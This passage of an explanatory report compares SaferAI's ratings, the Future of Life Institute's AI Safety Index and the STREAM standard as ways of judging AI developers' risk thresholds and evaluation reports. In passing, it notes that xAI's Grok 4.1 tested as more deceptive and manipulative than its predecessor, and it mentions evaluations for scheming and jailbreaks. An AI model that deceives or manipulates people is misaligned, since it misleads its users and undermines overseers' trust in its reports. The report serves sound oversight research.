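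| Risk tolerance as probability times severity | 2.3 | 0% |
| KRI thresholds in words | 2.2 | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) |
| KRI thresholds in numbers | 2.2 | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) |
| Security KCI thresholds in numbers | 0.9 | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| Deployment KCI thresholds in numbers | 0.9 | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Reasons why paired thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | 3.3 | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
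| A policy of halting if a KCI threshold is out of reach | 3.3 | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI) |

The five criteria that call for numbers are worth about 8.5 points in total, so a company could in principle give no numbers for any of them and still score above 90%. The lack of numerical thresholds is therefore not the main reason the best company scored only 34%.

The criterion for numerical KRI thresholds explains little of the difference between companies' overall scores, which range from 8% to 34%. The four companies with the best mark on it got a quarter of the 2.2 points available, or about 0.55, and those with the worst mark got none.

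Missing thresholds also lower scores indirectly, because several criteria in other parts of the rating refer back to them. Under risk treatment, for example, a company can earn 2.6 points for defining its safeguards against misuse precisely for every KCI threshold. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere all list safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring model outputs, but do not say which ones apply at which level of capability. Each got 25% on this criterion. Clear thresholds would have made a higher score easier to reach, though a company would still have had to define the safeguards for each one.

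### The results for twelve companies

The median overall score was 18%. In the table, "risk analysis" is the part of the rubric that contains the thresholds, and the columns to its right show its components.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk tolerance | KRIs in words | KRIs in numbers | All KCIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 21 | 7 | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 28 | 16 | 50 | 25 | 32 |
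| G42 | 24 | 18 | 7 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta | 21 | 27 | 22 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 21 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 38 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 13 | 7 | 25 | 10 | 11 |
| Amazon | 18 | 16 | 7 | 25 | 25 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 21 | 13 | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Magic | 11 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| Naver | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Cohere | 8 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

All figures are percentages. G42 is a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI helped to write, and Naver is a South Korean internet company. A few scores in the paper's discussion differ from those in its tables, probably because they are left over from an earlier draft. For instance, G42's governance score is 42% in one place and 38% in the other.

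Scores for risk analysis and evaluation ranged from 5% to 28%, with a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues call this the industry's weakest area, although the median for risk identification was one percentage point lower. Anthropic's lead comes from governance (49%) and risk treatment (41%), where it had the highest scores. On risk analysis and evaluation, it scored below OpenAI and Meta and the same as DeepMind and xAI.

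Meta scored well on risk tolerance because its framework describes the disasters it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. DeepMind's framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm", so SaferAI gave it 10% for describing its risk tolerance in words.

Some companies put numbers on severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neither company states how likely such an event would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable, so their risk tolerances are incomplete. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, or described a proper process for setting it. Only DeepMind got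 any marks for consulting others, receiving 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

### What the companies wrote instead of numbers

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds. The typical threshold is a phrase such as "meaningful uplift". Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what a search engine or textbook could provide. Doubling a novice's chance of success might be meaningful, and so might raising it by a tenth if the weapon were harmful enough. A company that writes only "meaningful" can decide how much uplift counts after it has seen the results.

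Stelling and colleagues single out one of OpenAI's thresholds as an exception. It concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it enables a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and if that faster pace lasts for several months.

This is much clearer than "meaningful uplift", and there is little room to argue about what counts as a generation. But it is an unusual KRI, because SaferAI wants an indicator that a company can measure before releasing a model, and OpenAI could confirm this one only after months of using the model in its own research. A developer that relied on it would learn that it had crossed the threshold only some time afterward. To be warned in time, it would need an earlier test, with a lower score as a proxy for the threshold. OpenAI's overall mark for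 numerical KRI thresholds was 25%, mostly because it states its thresholds for other risks in words.

When companies set numerical thresholds, these tend to concern AI research. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of frameworks found that Anthropic's thresholds were also verbal, except for one on AI research that the company tied to the rate of progress. DeepMind had a similar threshold, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, but its September 2025 revision replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Developers measure the pace of AI research anyway, but they have no comparable record of how many people tried to make a biological weapon and how far they got. This may be why biological risk has fewer numerical thresholds, even though companies test for it heavily.

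DeepMind's revision also merged two cybersecurity thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without them. DeepMind may have had good reasons for the changes, but it published no explanation that outsiders could assess.

Other thresholds depend on what competitors do, so they are not really fixed in advance, even if a company wrote them down years before. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's disaster scenarios, so a model just as dangerous as one already on the market might not reach it. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Stelling and colleagues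 marked such clauses down because they lower each company's standard whenever another's falls. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out the opposite problem, that a company with fixed thresholds is at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards. Both problems are real, and a company acting alone cannot do much about them.

Companies scored lower on thresholds for safeguards than on thresholds for capabilities. None scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, and ten of the twelve scored zero. Stelling and colleagues looked for statements such as "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), but they say no company made one.

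According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI promised in its August 2025 framework to keep its model's answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This looks much like the kind of target SaferAI had in mind, yet xAI scored zero. The reason is probably that the criterion requires a safeguard target for each key risk indicator (KRI) threshold. The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had not connected its number to any particular threat or safeguards. If so, xAI scored zero more for failing to link its target to a threshold than for lacking a target. Outsiders could still check xAI's claim, unlike most of the other developers' claims.

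Security is the only area where a company got substantial credit for numbers. DeepMind got 50% for matching each capability threshold in its framework to a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. It also got the best mark, again 50%, for explaining why its pairs of thresholds are adequate. For example, it argues that models need stronger security if a thief could use them to develop still more powerful ones. No company showed, or could have shown, in advance that its paired thresholds would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance, because no framework included a usable tolerance.

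### The peer ceiling

The top score of 34% is hard to interpret by itself because the criteria describe what SaferAI thinks companies ought to do, based on industries that have managed risk for much longer. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. To show how much is feasible today, they calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best mark that any company received on each criterion and applying the weights. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median.

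The correct ceiling is 54%, though the paper's conclusion still gives the earlier figure of 51%. The difference comes entirely from risk analysis and evaluation, where the earlier ceiling was OpenAI's score of 28%. Combining the best scores on each criterion gives 39%.

The ceiling varies a good deal among the four parts of the rubric. It is 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. AI companies can copy board committees, risk officers and internal audits from industries such as banking and aviation. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for it may not exist yet. Consistent with this, a company that copied the industry's best numerical KRI thresholds would still lose three-quarters of the points for them.

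The ceiling may overstate what is feasible. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) set the best mark on 24 of the 65 criteria, and a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep the promise soon. The ceiling also combines practices that no single company has tried to run together.

SaferAI's staff have continued to work on the quantitative risk modeling that their ratings presuppose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists unresolved questions about how to do this modeling, drawn from a workshop of 22 experts. Two contributors, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had helped write the procedure behind the ratings. If specialists still have basic questions about how to get from a test score to a probability of harm, it is a bit harsh to mark companies down for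 not having done it.

This excuse does not justify every missing threshold, and neither does Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous capability levels. A developer can state the refusal rate it expects from its filters without a risk model. xAI did so, although the number was only loosely connected to the rest of its framework.

### Promises, practice and judgement

A score based on promises can be too low for a company that manages risks well but writes little about it, or too high for one that writes a great deal but doesn't follow through. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies ought to publish the practices in their criteria anyway, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Only independent audits would show whether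 a company's practices are better or worse than its score suggests.

California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. This might bring companies' practices closer to their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company's lawyers might well prefer "may" to "will" in the text that SaferAI grades, and they have reason to avoid numerical thresholds, which are about the easiest promises to catch a company breaking.

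The graders also do not assess whether a threshold is adequate. A company can set one so high that a model would be dangerous long before reaching it and still receive credit for defining it. Stein-Perlman could object to particular thresholds because he was reading system cards, but SaferAI cannot identify such problems from a framework alone. It would need companies' internal documents and data on whether their safeguards work. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, because a precise threshold that no model will reach for years requires no action from a company, yet it scores higher than a cautious one in vaguer language.

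Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins. Some of their marks are open to question. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues describe this commitment as heavily hedged, yet they gave it 50% for a halting policy, the same as OpenAI's plain commitment to halt development at its highest capability level. They also gave Meta 75% for its qualitative security thresholds, because its framework limits access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. A few months after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta's framework contained no KCIs to go with its KRIs.

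Marks have also changed when frameworks did not. OpenAI's mark for KRI thresholds in words was 90% in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 sheet and 50% in the April 2026 version of SaferAI's paper, though OpenAI had not revised its framework in between. One cause may be a change in the criterion, which required thresholds for "most risks" in July and now requires them for "all risks". DeepMind fell from 90% to 25% on the same criterion. Stelling and colleagues attribute its lower mark to vaguer definitions in its September revision. These surely contributed, but OpenAI's fall suggests that DeepMind would have lost marks even without the revision. Anthropic's and xAI's marks for thresholds also changed.

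Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that outsiders can follow each company's progress, but it has changed too much for that, at least for thresholds stated in words. Readers can check any of the 780 marks, because the paper includes the quotation and reasoning behind each one. They also need to know which version of a framework was graded. Anthropic's marks are for its May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished grading.

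## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades both the promises that SaferAI marks and the test reports that Stein-Perlman criticised. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It has published four editions since December 2024. For each one, a panel of outside experts gave AI companies letter grades. The institute hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve them.

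### How the panel arrives at a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from system cards, safety frameworks, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom publish, such as how much access outside testers get. Five companies answered. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The resulting grading sheets fill about 85 pages of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

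Seven experts then graded the companies as volunteers. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, the machine learning researcher David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer graded only domains that suited their expertise, giving a company one letter for a whole domain, such as Safety Frameworks. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may treat vague thresholds as a framework's main failing while another gives them little weight. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores equally.

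An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Suppose every reviewer lowered a company from C+ to C in one domain. The domain score would fall by 0.3, and the overall score would fall by

0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05.

This is very little on a scale that runs to 4.3, but it can change the overall letter. The institute evidently rounds down, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 earned it a C and a C+ is worth 2.3. In the previous edition OpenAI had scored 2.31 and received a C+, so it lost a grade over a difference of 0.03. Anthropic, at 2.66, was one step in one domain away from a B-. (One passage of the 2026 report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+. The grade table has C, which fits the score.)

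The domain grades are less informative than the overall grades because the institute publishes them only as letters, and an F can stand for any average below 0.7. Mistral received an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. A D- means an average below 1.0, so that domain added less than 0.17 to Mistral's overall score of 0.33. The rest came from the domains Mistral failed, so at least one reviewer gave it something better than an F in one of them.

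### Where thresholds count

The Risk Assessment domain concerns tests that a company has run on its flagship model. Three of its six indicators cover the company's own dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation and human uplift trials. The other three cover outside review, outside testing and rewards for people who find flaws. None of the six covers setting thresholds beforehand, and the domain's grading scale does not mention them. But the sheet on dangerous capability evaluations has entries for what the company concluded about each risk and why, so a reviewer can notice when a company reached a conclusion without a stated criterion.

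The Safety Frameworks domain covers what companies promise to do. The institute took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but the institute's own panel did the grading. One indicator, Risk Analysis and Evaluation, concerns whether a company has turned its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. The institute included it because it expects companies without such thresholds to make ad hoc decisions under pressure.

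Thresholds also appear in the grading scale for the whole domain. A robust framework with "defined thresholds" and only minor gaps gets a B, while one that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail" gets a C. If reviewers followed the scale literally, vague thresholds could lower a company's domain grade by a full letter, or 1.0, and its overall score by 0.17. The drop would be the same if all four indicators counted equally and a company got an F instead of an A for its thresholds. A change of 0.17 would not have altered the order of the top four companies in 2026.

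These are only illustrations, because the reviewers do not have to follow the scale. The description of a C also combines two failings, so a company with excellent thresholds and poor governance could get the same grade as one with the opposite problem.

The sheets list each company's practices alongside the relevant legal provisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for clear and measurable thresholds with safety margins, similar to the buffer Stein-Perlman wanted. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe the thresholds they use, which allows qualitative thresholds. The institute provides these provisions as context and does not tell reviewers to grade by them.

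### What the sheets record about the five companies with frameworks

The staff examined Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its separate compliance framework. The framework defines large-scale harm much as California's law does, using figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In both documents, Anthropic still states its capability thresholds mostly in words, apart from a partly numerical definition for AI research in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

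Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7, its flagship in the 2026 index, had passed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so it required protections at least as strong as those it had introduced with Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons because its experts had found the model good at synthesising published work but weak at new approaches, and because the model had trailed Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, on two biological design tasks. Anthropic did not record what score would have reversed this conclusion.

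For AI research, Anthropic relied partly on having observed no sustained doubling in how fast its models were improving. It also relied on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. An outsider with the right data could check for a doubling but could not check the officer's impression of daily work inside the company.

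The staff found no clear mapping in OpenAI's framework between capability levels and particular tests or scores, apart from the AI research threshold that SaferAI also singled out. But the sheet on testing records that GPT-5.5 scored below "pre-determined quantitative thresholds" on some biological tests. These tests, which covered autonomous laboratory and design work, were the most relevant to Critical, the highest level in the framework. OpenAI had therefore set rule-out scores for at least one important decision, and a rater who read only the framework would have missed them. The sheet doesn't give the cut-offs for Critical, though it includes a few points of comparison, such as the 36.4% that an expert at the 80th percentile scored on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

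In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 had saturated OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI still placed it below Critical because it could not independently produce a complete working attack on hardened, real-world targets. This criterion is not numerical, but it is fairly good because experts could probably agree on whether a model had produced such an attack.

Google DeepMind's framework has three kinds of marker. Critical capability levels indicate a risk of severe harm, and tracked capability levels indicate a risk of significant but lesser harm. Alert thresholds come slightly before the critical levels and indicate that a model may reach one before the next assessment. The staff described the scheme as "qualitative throughout" and found no detailed account of how severe harm differs from significant harm.

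Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it stayed below the alert thresholds for the other risks. For AI research, DeepMind compared the model's average score on RE-Bench with the alert threshold, leaving out two of the seven tasks because they require internet access. DeepMind evidently had a cut-off score in mind, but the model's sheet does not give one. Outsiders therefore still cannot apply DeepMind's thresholds to its next model, a problem they also had with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

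Meta's framework, revised in April 2026, contains the closest thing to a published rule-out criterion. For two of the three cyber disasters it wants to prevent, Meta first runs a set of simple challenges. A model that scores below a fixed level counts as "moderate or lower" risk, and one that scores higher moves on to a harder set. Meta uses a similar two-step procedure for loss of control, in which a model must first show a minimum level of ability and then do well on complex, realistic tasks.

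For chemical and biological weapons, however, Meta disclosed no benchmarks or scores. It promised only a combination of automated tests, adversarial testing and human studies. Its flagship model, Muse Spark, turned out to need a threshold in this area, because Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without safeguards. Meta classed the model as high risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. The decision was cautious, but nobody outside Meta can tell what score would have led to a different one.

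xAI has the opposite problem. Its framework has a numerical limit for loss of control as well as the one for biology and chemistry, but xAI has still not tied either to specific threats or safeguards. xAI also reserved the right to release a model whose benefits outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. Its system card for Grok 4.1 reported test scores without assigning the model a risk level. The model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor on xAI's tests, and xAI had set no formal threshold by which to judge whether the increase mattered.

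### The four companies without frameworks

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework. The three Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that call on them to define realistic "safety risk baselines", and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments. The staff included these documents for reference but did not treat them as frameworks.

Three of the four also published no dangerous capability results for the models in the index. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in real software. The staff noted that Z.ai had not presented this as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai drew no conclusion about danger from its result, so the score shows only how well the model performs the task.

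A missing threshold is a secondary problem for companies like these, which would first have to run the tests, or publish them if they already run them.

### From the first edition to Winter 2025

The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+ and xAI got a D-, according to the United Nations University. The six domains it graded already included Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

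The second edition appeared in July 2025 and covered seven companies. In the institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) reported incremental progress at some companies but "dangerous gaps" in risk assessment. The institute's sheet on thresholds that summer included a percentage mark for each of SaferAI's criteria. The 2026 sheets describe the frameworks without marking them, so reviewers no longer have SaferAI's marks to consider.

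In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a B in Risk Assessment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each received a C+ in Safety Frameworks. The widest gaps between these three and the other companies were in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* attributed these gaps to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes and uneven use of robust evaluations. The institute later described the shortage of numerical thresholds as a weakness that had persisted since earlier editions.

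The table compares the Winter 2025 grades in the two relevant domains with those from Summer 2026.

| Company | Risk Assessment, Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment, Summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | D- | D+ | D |
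| Z.ai | D+ | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | not graded | F |

Six of the eight companies that appeared in both editions got a lower grade for Risk Assessment in 2026, although its indicators had not changed. One possible reason for the leaders' decline is that no company ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Anthropic had run one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. Developers often define their biological thresholds in terms of uplift, so such a trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model has crossed one. Without a trial, a developer has to infer the answer from question sets and expert opinion.

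The drop to an F for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek is harder to explain. They may have disclosed less about their newer models, or the panel may have become stricter. Trager had joined the panel since the previous edition, though the other members were largely the same. The institute says its scales represent absolute standards, which should make the grades comparable over time, but readers cannot tell whether a company's behavior changed or the reviewers' expectations did.

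### Summer 2026 in full

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
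| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Current Harms" covers matters such as safety benchmarks, privacy and military use. "Existential Safety" covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

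The three leading companies received a C+ for Risk Assessment, though the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. One praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for scheming. DeepMind was a little behind because its system cards were less detailed. xAI received a D- for what a reviewer called "gaping holes", including a lack of results on AI research ability.

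Another reviewer thought that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". That choice comes before setting a pass mark, and a developer can set a precise threshold for one threat without ever examining another that is just as serious. That developer would still do well on most rubrics, including SaferAI's criterion for numerical thresholds if it had one for every risk on its own list.

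The panel also found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' evaluations. This matters for thresholds because a company usually decides for itself whether its model has crossed one. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company's employees had been using it widely for some time. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the results of those tests would have come too late to limit that internal use.

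The institute reported that thresholds in developers' safety frameworks were "rarely quantitative", which left the public unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. But Anthropic received the highest grade in this domain, a B-, with mostly verbal thresholds, while xAI received a D despite having numerical ones. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat modeling, as well as outside reviews. They faulted xAI for giving nobody clear authority to act on its thresholds, which made them "effectively non-binding". They also criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for its treatment of chemical and biological risks.

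Several reviewers were more worried about what happens after a model crosses a threshold. In the first version of its framework, DeepMind wrote that it "would" put further deployment or development on hold if its safeguards were not ready. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and the third contained no such commitment. OpenAI's original framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. The 2025 version lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause unilaterally with conditions that depend on its competitors.

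One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In a statement on the index's website, Russell accused companies of planning to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-. The panel may have thought that the company's outside reviews and fuller documentation outweighed its weaker pledge, or the reviewers may have disagreed and outvoted the harshest critic. The published grades and anonymous comments don't show which explanation is right.

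### The advice to each company

The institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". It advised OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable, divide them into risk tiers, let outsiders enforce them, and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It also advised DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tiered, and xAI to test for more dangers and tie its thresholds to binding safeguards and release decisions. It urged the other four companies to publish a full safety framework.

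This advice fits the evidence in the sheets fairly well. xAI, for instance, already has numbers, and more of them would do little good unless they affected its decisions. But the website says the recommendations would let companies raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". That is hard to believe of the advice to Anthropic, because SaferAI's own staff regard basic questions about how to turn test scores into estimates of risk as unresolved.

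OpenAI and DeepMind appear to have cut-off scores for some of their tests already, so they could publish them with a short explanation. If publishing a cut-off would help someone misuse a model or design around the test, they could show it to an outside reviewer instead. Neither step would require new science, and either would let outsiders check the next model against the same standard. The institute's recommendations do not distinguish between numbers that a company keeps private and numbers that nobody yet knows how to calculate.

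### The case for expert discretion, and its cost

The institute sets no fixed weights so that experts can emphasise the practices they consider most critical. This helps in judging thresholds, because fixed weights would have to anticipate every case. Under a checklist, a developer can earn credit for a number that affects no decision, or lose credit for a useful number because it is in the wrong document. An expert can see that xAI's limits are precise but have little force, and can decide that Meta's silence on biological weapons matters more than its clear procedure for cyberattacks, because a biological attack could kill far more people.

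Nobody outside the process can tell how much a missing threshold lowered a grade in the index. SaferAI's ratings let a reader calculate what each criterion is worth, look up a company's mark and dispute the reasoning, whereas the index shows only the range containing the average grade from several experts who saw the same evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot see whether the experts agreed. It acknowledges that letting reviewers choose their own weights is in tension with keeping the grades consistent, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

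OpenAI and xAI did not change their frameworks between the last two editions, so their grades provide a rough test of the panel's consistency. OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, received a C+ both times. xAI's, from August 2025, went from a D+ to a D, which could be a very small change in the average. This suggests that the panel's standards for frameworks were fairly stable, although two cases prove little and reviewers could have had good reasons to reconsider a document after seeing how a company used it.

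Expert reviewers' discretion cannot make up for missing information. The institute relies mainly on public documents and has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it cannot verify what companies say. It also admits that it is difficult to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. DeepMind, for example, has not published its alert scores, so an expert reviewer knows no more than any other reader about whether they are sensible or far too high.

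The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help its case. In February 2026, it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state safety rules. In its 2026 report, the institute concludes that the credibility of AI safety can no longer depend on companies governing themselves. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reported that the findings suggest the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

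The outside panel assigns the grades, which gives some protection against bias. But the institute chooses the reviewers, the companies and the indicators, and its staff select the evidence. Its views are visible in the Information Sharing domain, where one of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither indicator belongs to the two domains that involve thresholds.

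The Future of Life Institute wants regulation, so it has an obvious interest in giving the whole industry low grades and a much weaker one in placing DeepMind below OpenAI. The general level of the grades therefore deserves more suspicion than the ranking. The factual entries on thresholds are easier to trust than either, because the institute's staff usually cite page numbers in the companies' documents. A sceptic can open OpenAI's framework and check whether it lacks a link between capability levels and test scores.

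## STREAM: checking individual chemical and biological test reports

Graders use STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, to check one chemical or biological test at a time. They look at whether the developer's system card gives readers enough detail to interpret the test's result. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, gives a single letter grade for all of a company's testing.

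McCaslin and colleagues published the standard in August 2025. Most of them work at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI or Stanford University. The three lead authors wrote separate drafts, building on an older checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, and then merged them. They took comments from 23 outside experts, including some at AI companies. They also thank Stein-Perlman, so STREAM's criteria and his complaints about system cards are not entirely independent.

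The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how its designers built and marked it, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with humans or another baseline, and interpretation. No test has to meet all 28, because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and those for tests marked by another model. The five criteria on interpretation apply once to a card's whole chemical and biological section. This first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks).

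### The two criteria on thresholds

Under criterion 1(ii), the developer must state, for a single test, "what evaluation results would 'rule in' or 'rule out' capabilities of concern, if any". Criterion 6(ii) covers the developer's overall conclusion about the model: "Does the report give 'falsification' conditions for its conclusions, and state whether pre-registered?" A falsification condition is a result that would have shown the conclusion to be wrong. Pre-registering it means recording it before testing, either publicly or with a credible outside party.

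| Criterion | Needed for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1(ii) | Say whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, or say that the test plays no part in the risk assessment | Give the scores that would count as such evidence, justify them briefly, and say when in the process the developer chose them |
| 6(ii) | Say what combination of results or other evidence would have changed the conclusion, especially to a higher level of risk | Say whether the developer pre-registered this |

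Full credit is worth 1 point and half credit 0.5. Items in the right-hand column cannot make up for a missing item in the middle one. If a developer reports a cut-off of 80% but doesn't indicate whether reaching it would be strong evidence of anything, a strict grader could give it no credit on 1(ii).

Neither criterion requires a developer to have set its threshold in advance. McCaslin and colleagues recommend doing so, because it stops a company from changing the threshold to suit its results. But a developer that admits it chose the threshold after seeing the score, or did not pre-register its falsification conditions, can still earn the full point on the relevant criterion. This makes sense in a reporting standard, since readers can use the admission to judge how far to trust the threshold. However, full marks on both criteria do not show that a company had a predefined threshold.

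The standard includes a specimen answer for 6(ii). An invented developer tells the British and American government AI institutes, before testing, that it will raise its model's risk level if at least three of five things happen:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- novices' success rises by at least 30 percentage points when they use the model
- testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time
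- the threat level rises sharply in four or more internally tested scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger protections

Suppose the model beats the experts on six benchmarks and testers get past its safeguards 45% of the time, but novices improve by only 25 points and the other two conditions are not met. The risk level would stay the same, though it would rise if novices improved by another five points. No single benchmark determines the risk level, but a reader can tell exactly which results would have changed it.

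### Which score to compare with the threshold

A developer that has set a cut-off must still choose which score to compare with it. Another of the standard's invented models averages 47.3% on a test and reaches 68.8% in its best run. With more time, extra software to help it work through the problems, and the best of five answers counted, it averages 63.7%. The standard's example for 1(ii), written for a different test, sets the rule-out cut-off at 60%. If that cut-off applied here, the 47.3% average would be low enough to clear the model, but the other two scores would be too high.

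STREAM has separate criteria for reporting averages, alternative testing conditions and the highest score obtained. But criterion 1(ii) does not require the developer to say which of these figures it will compare with the cut-off. This looks like a gap, because choosing the figure after testing gives a company much the same freedom as choosing the cut-off after testing.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

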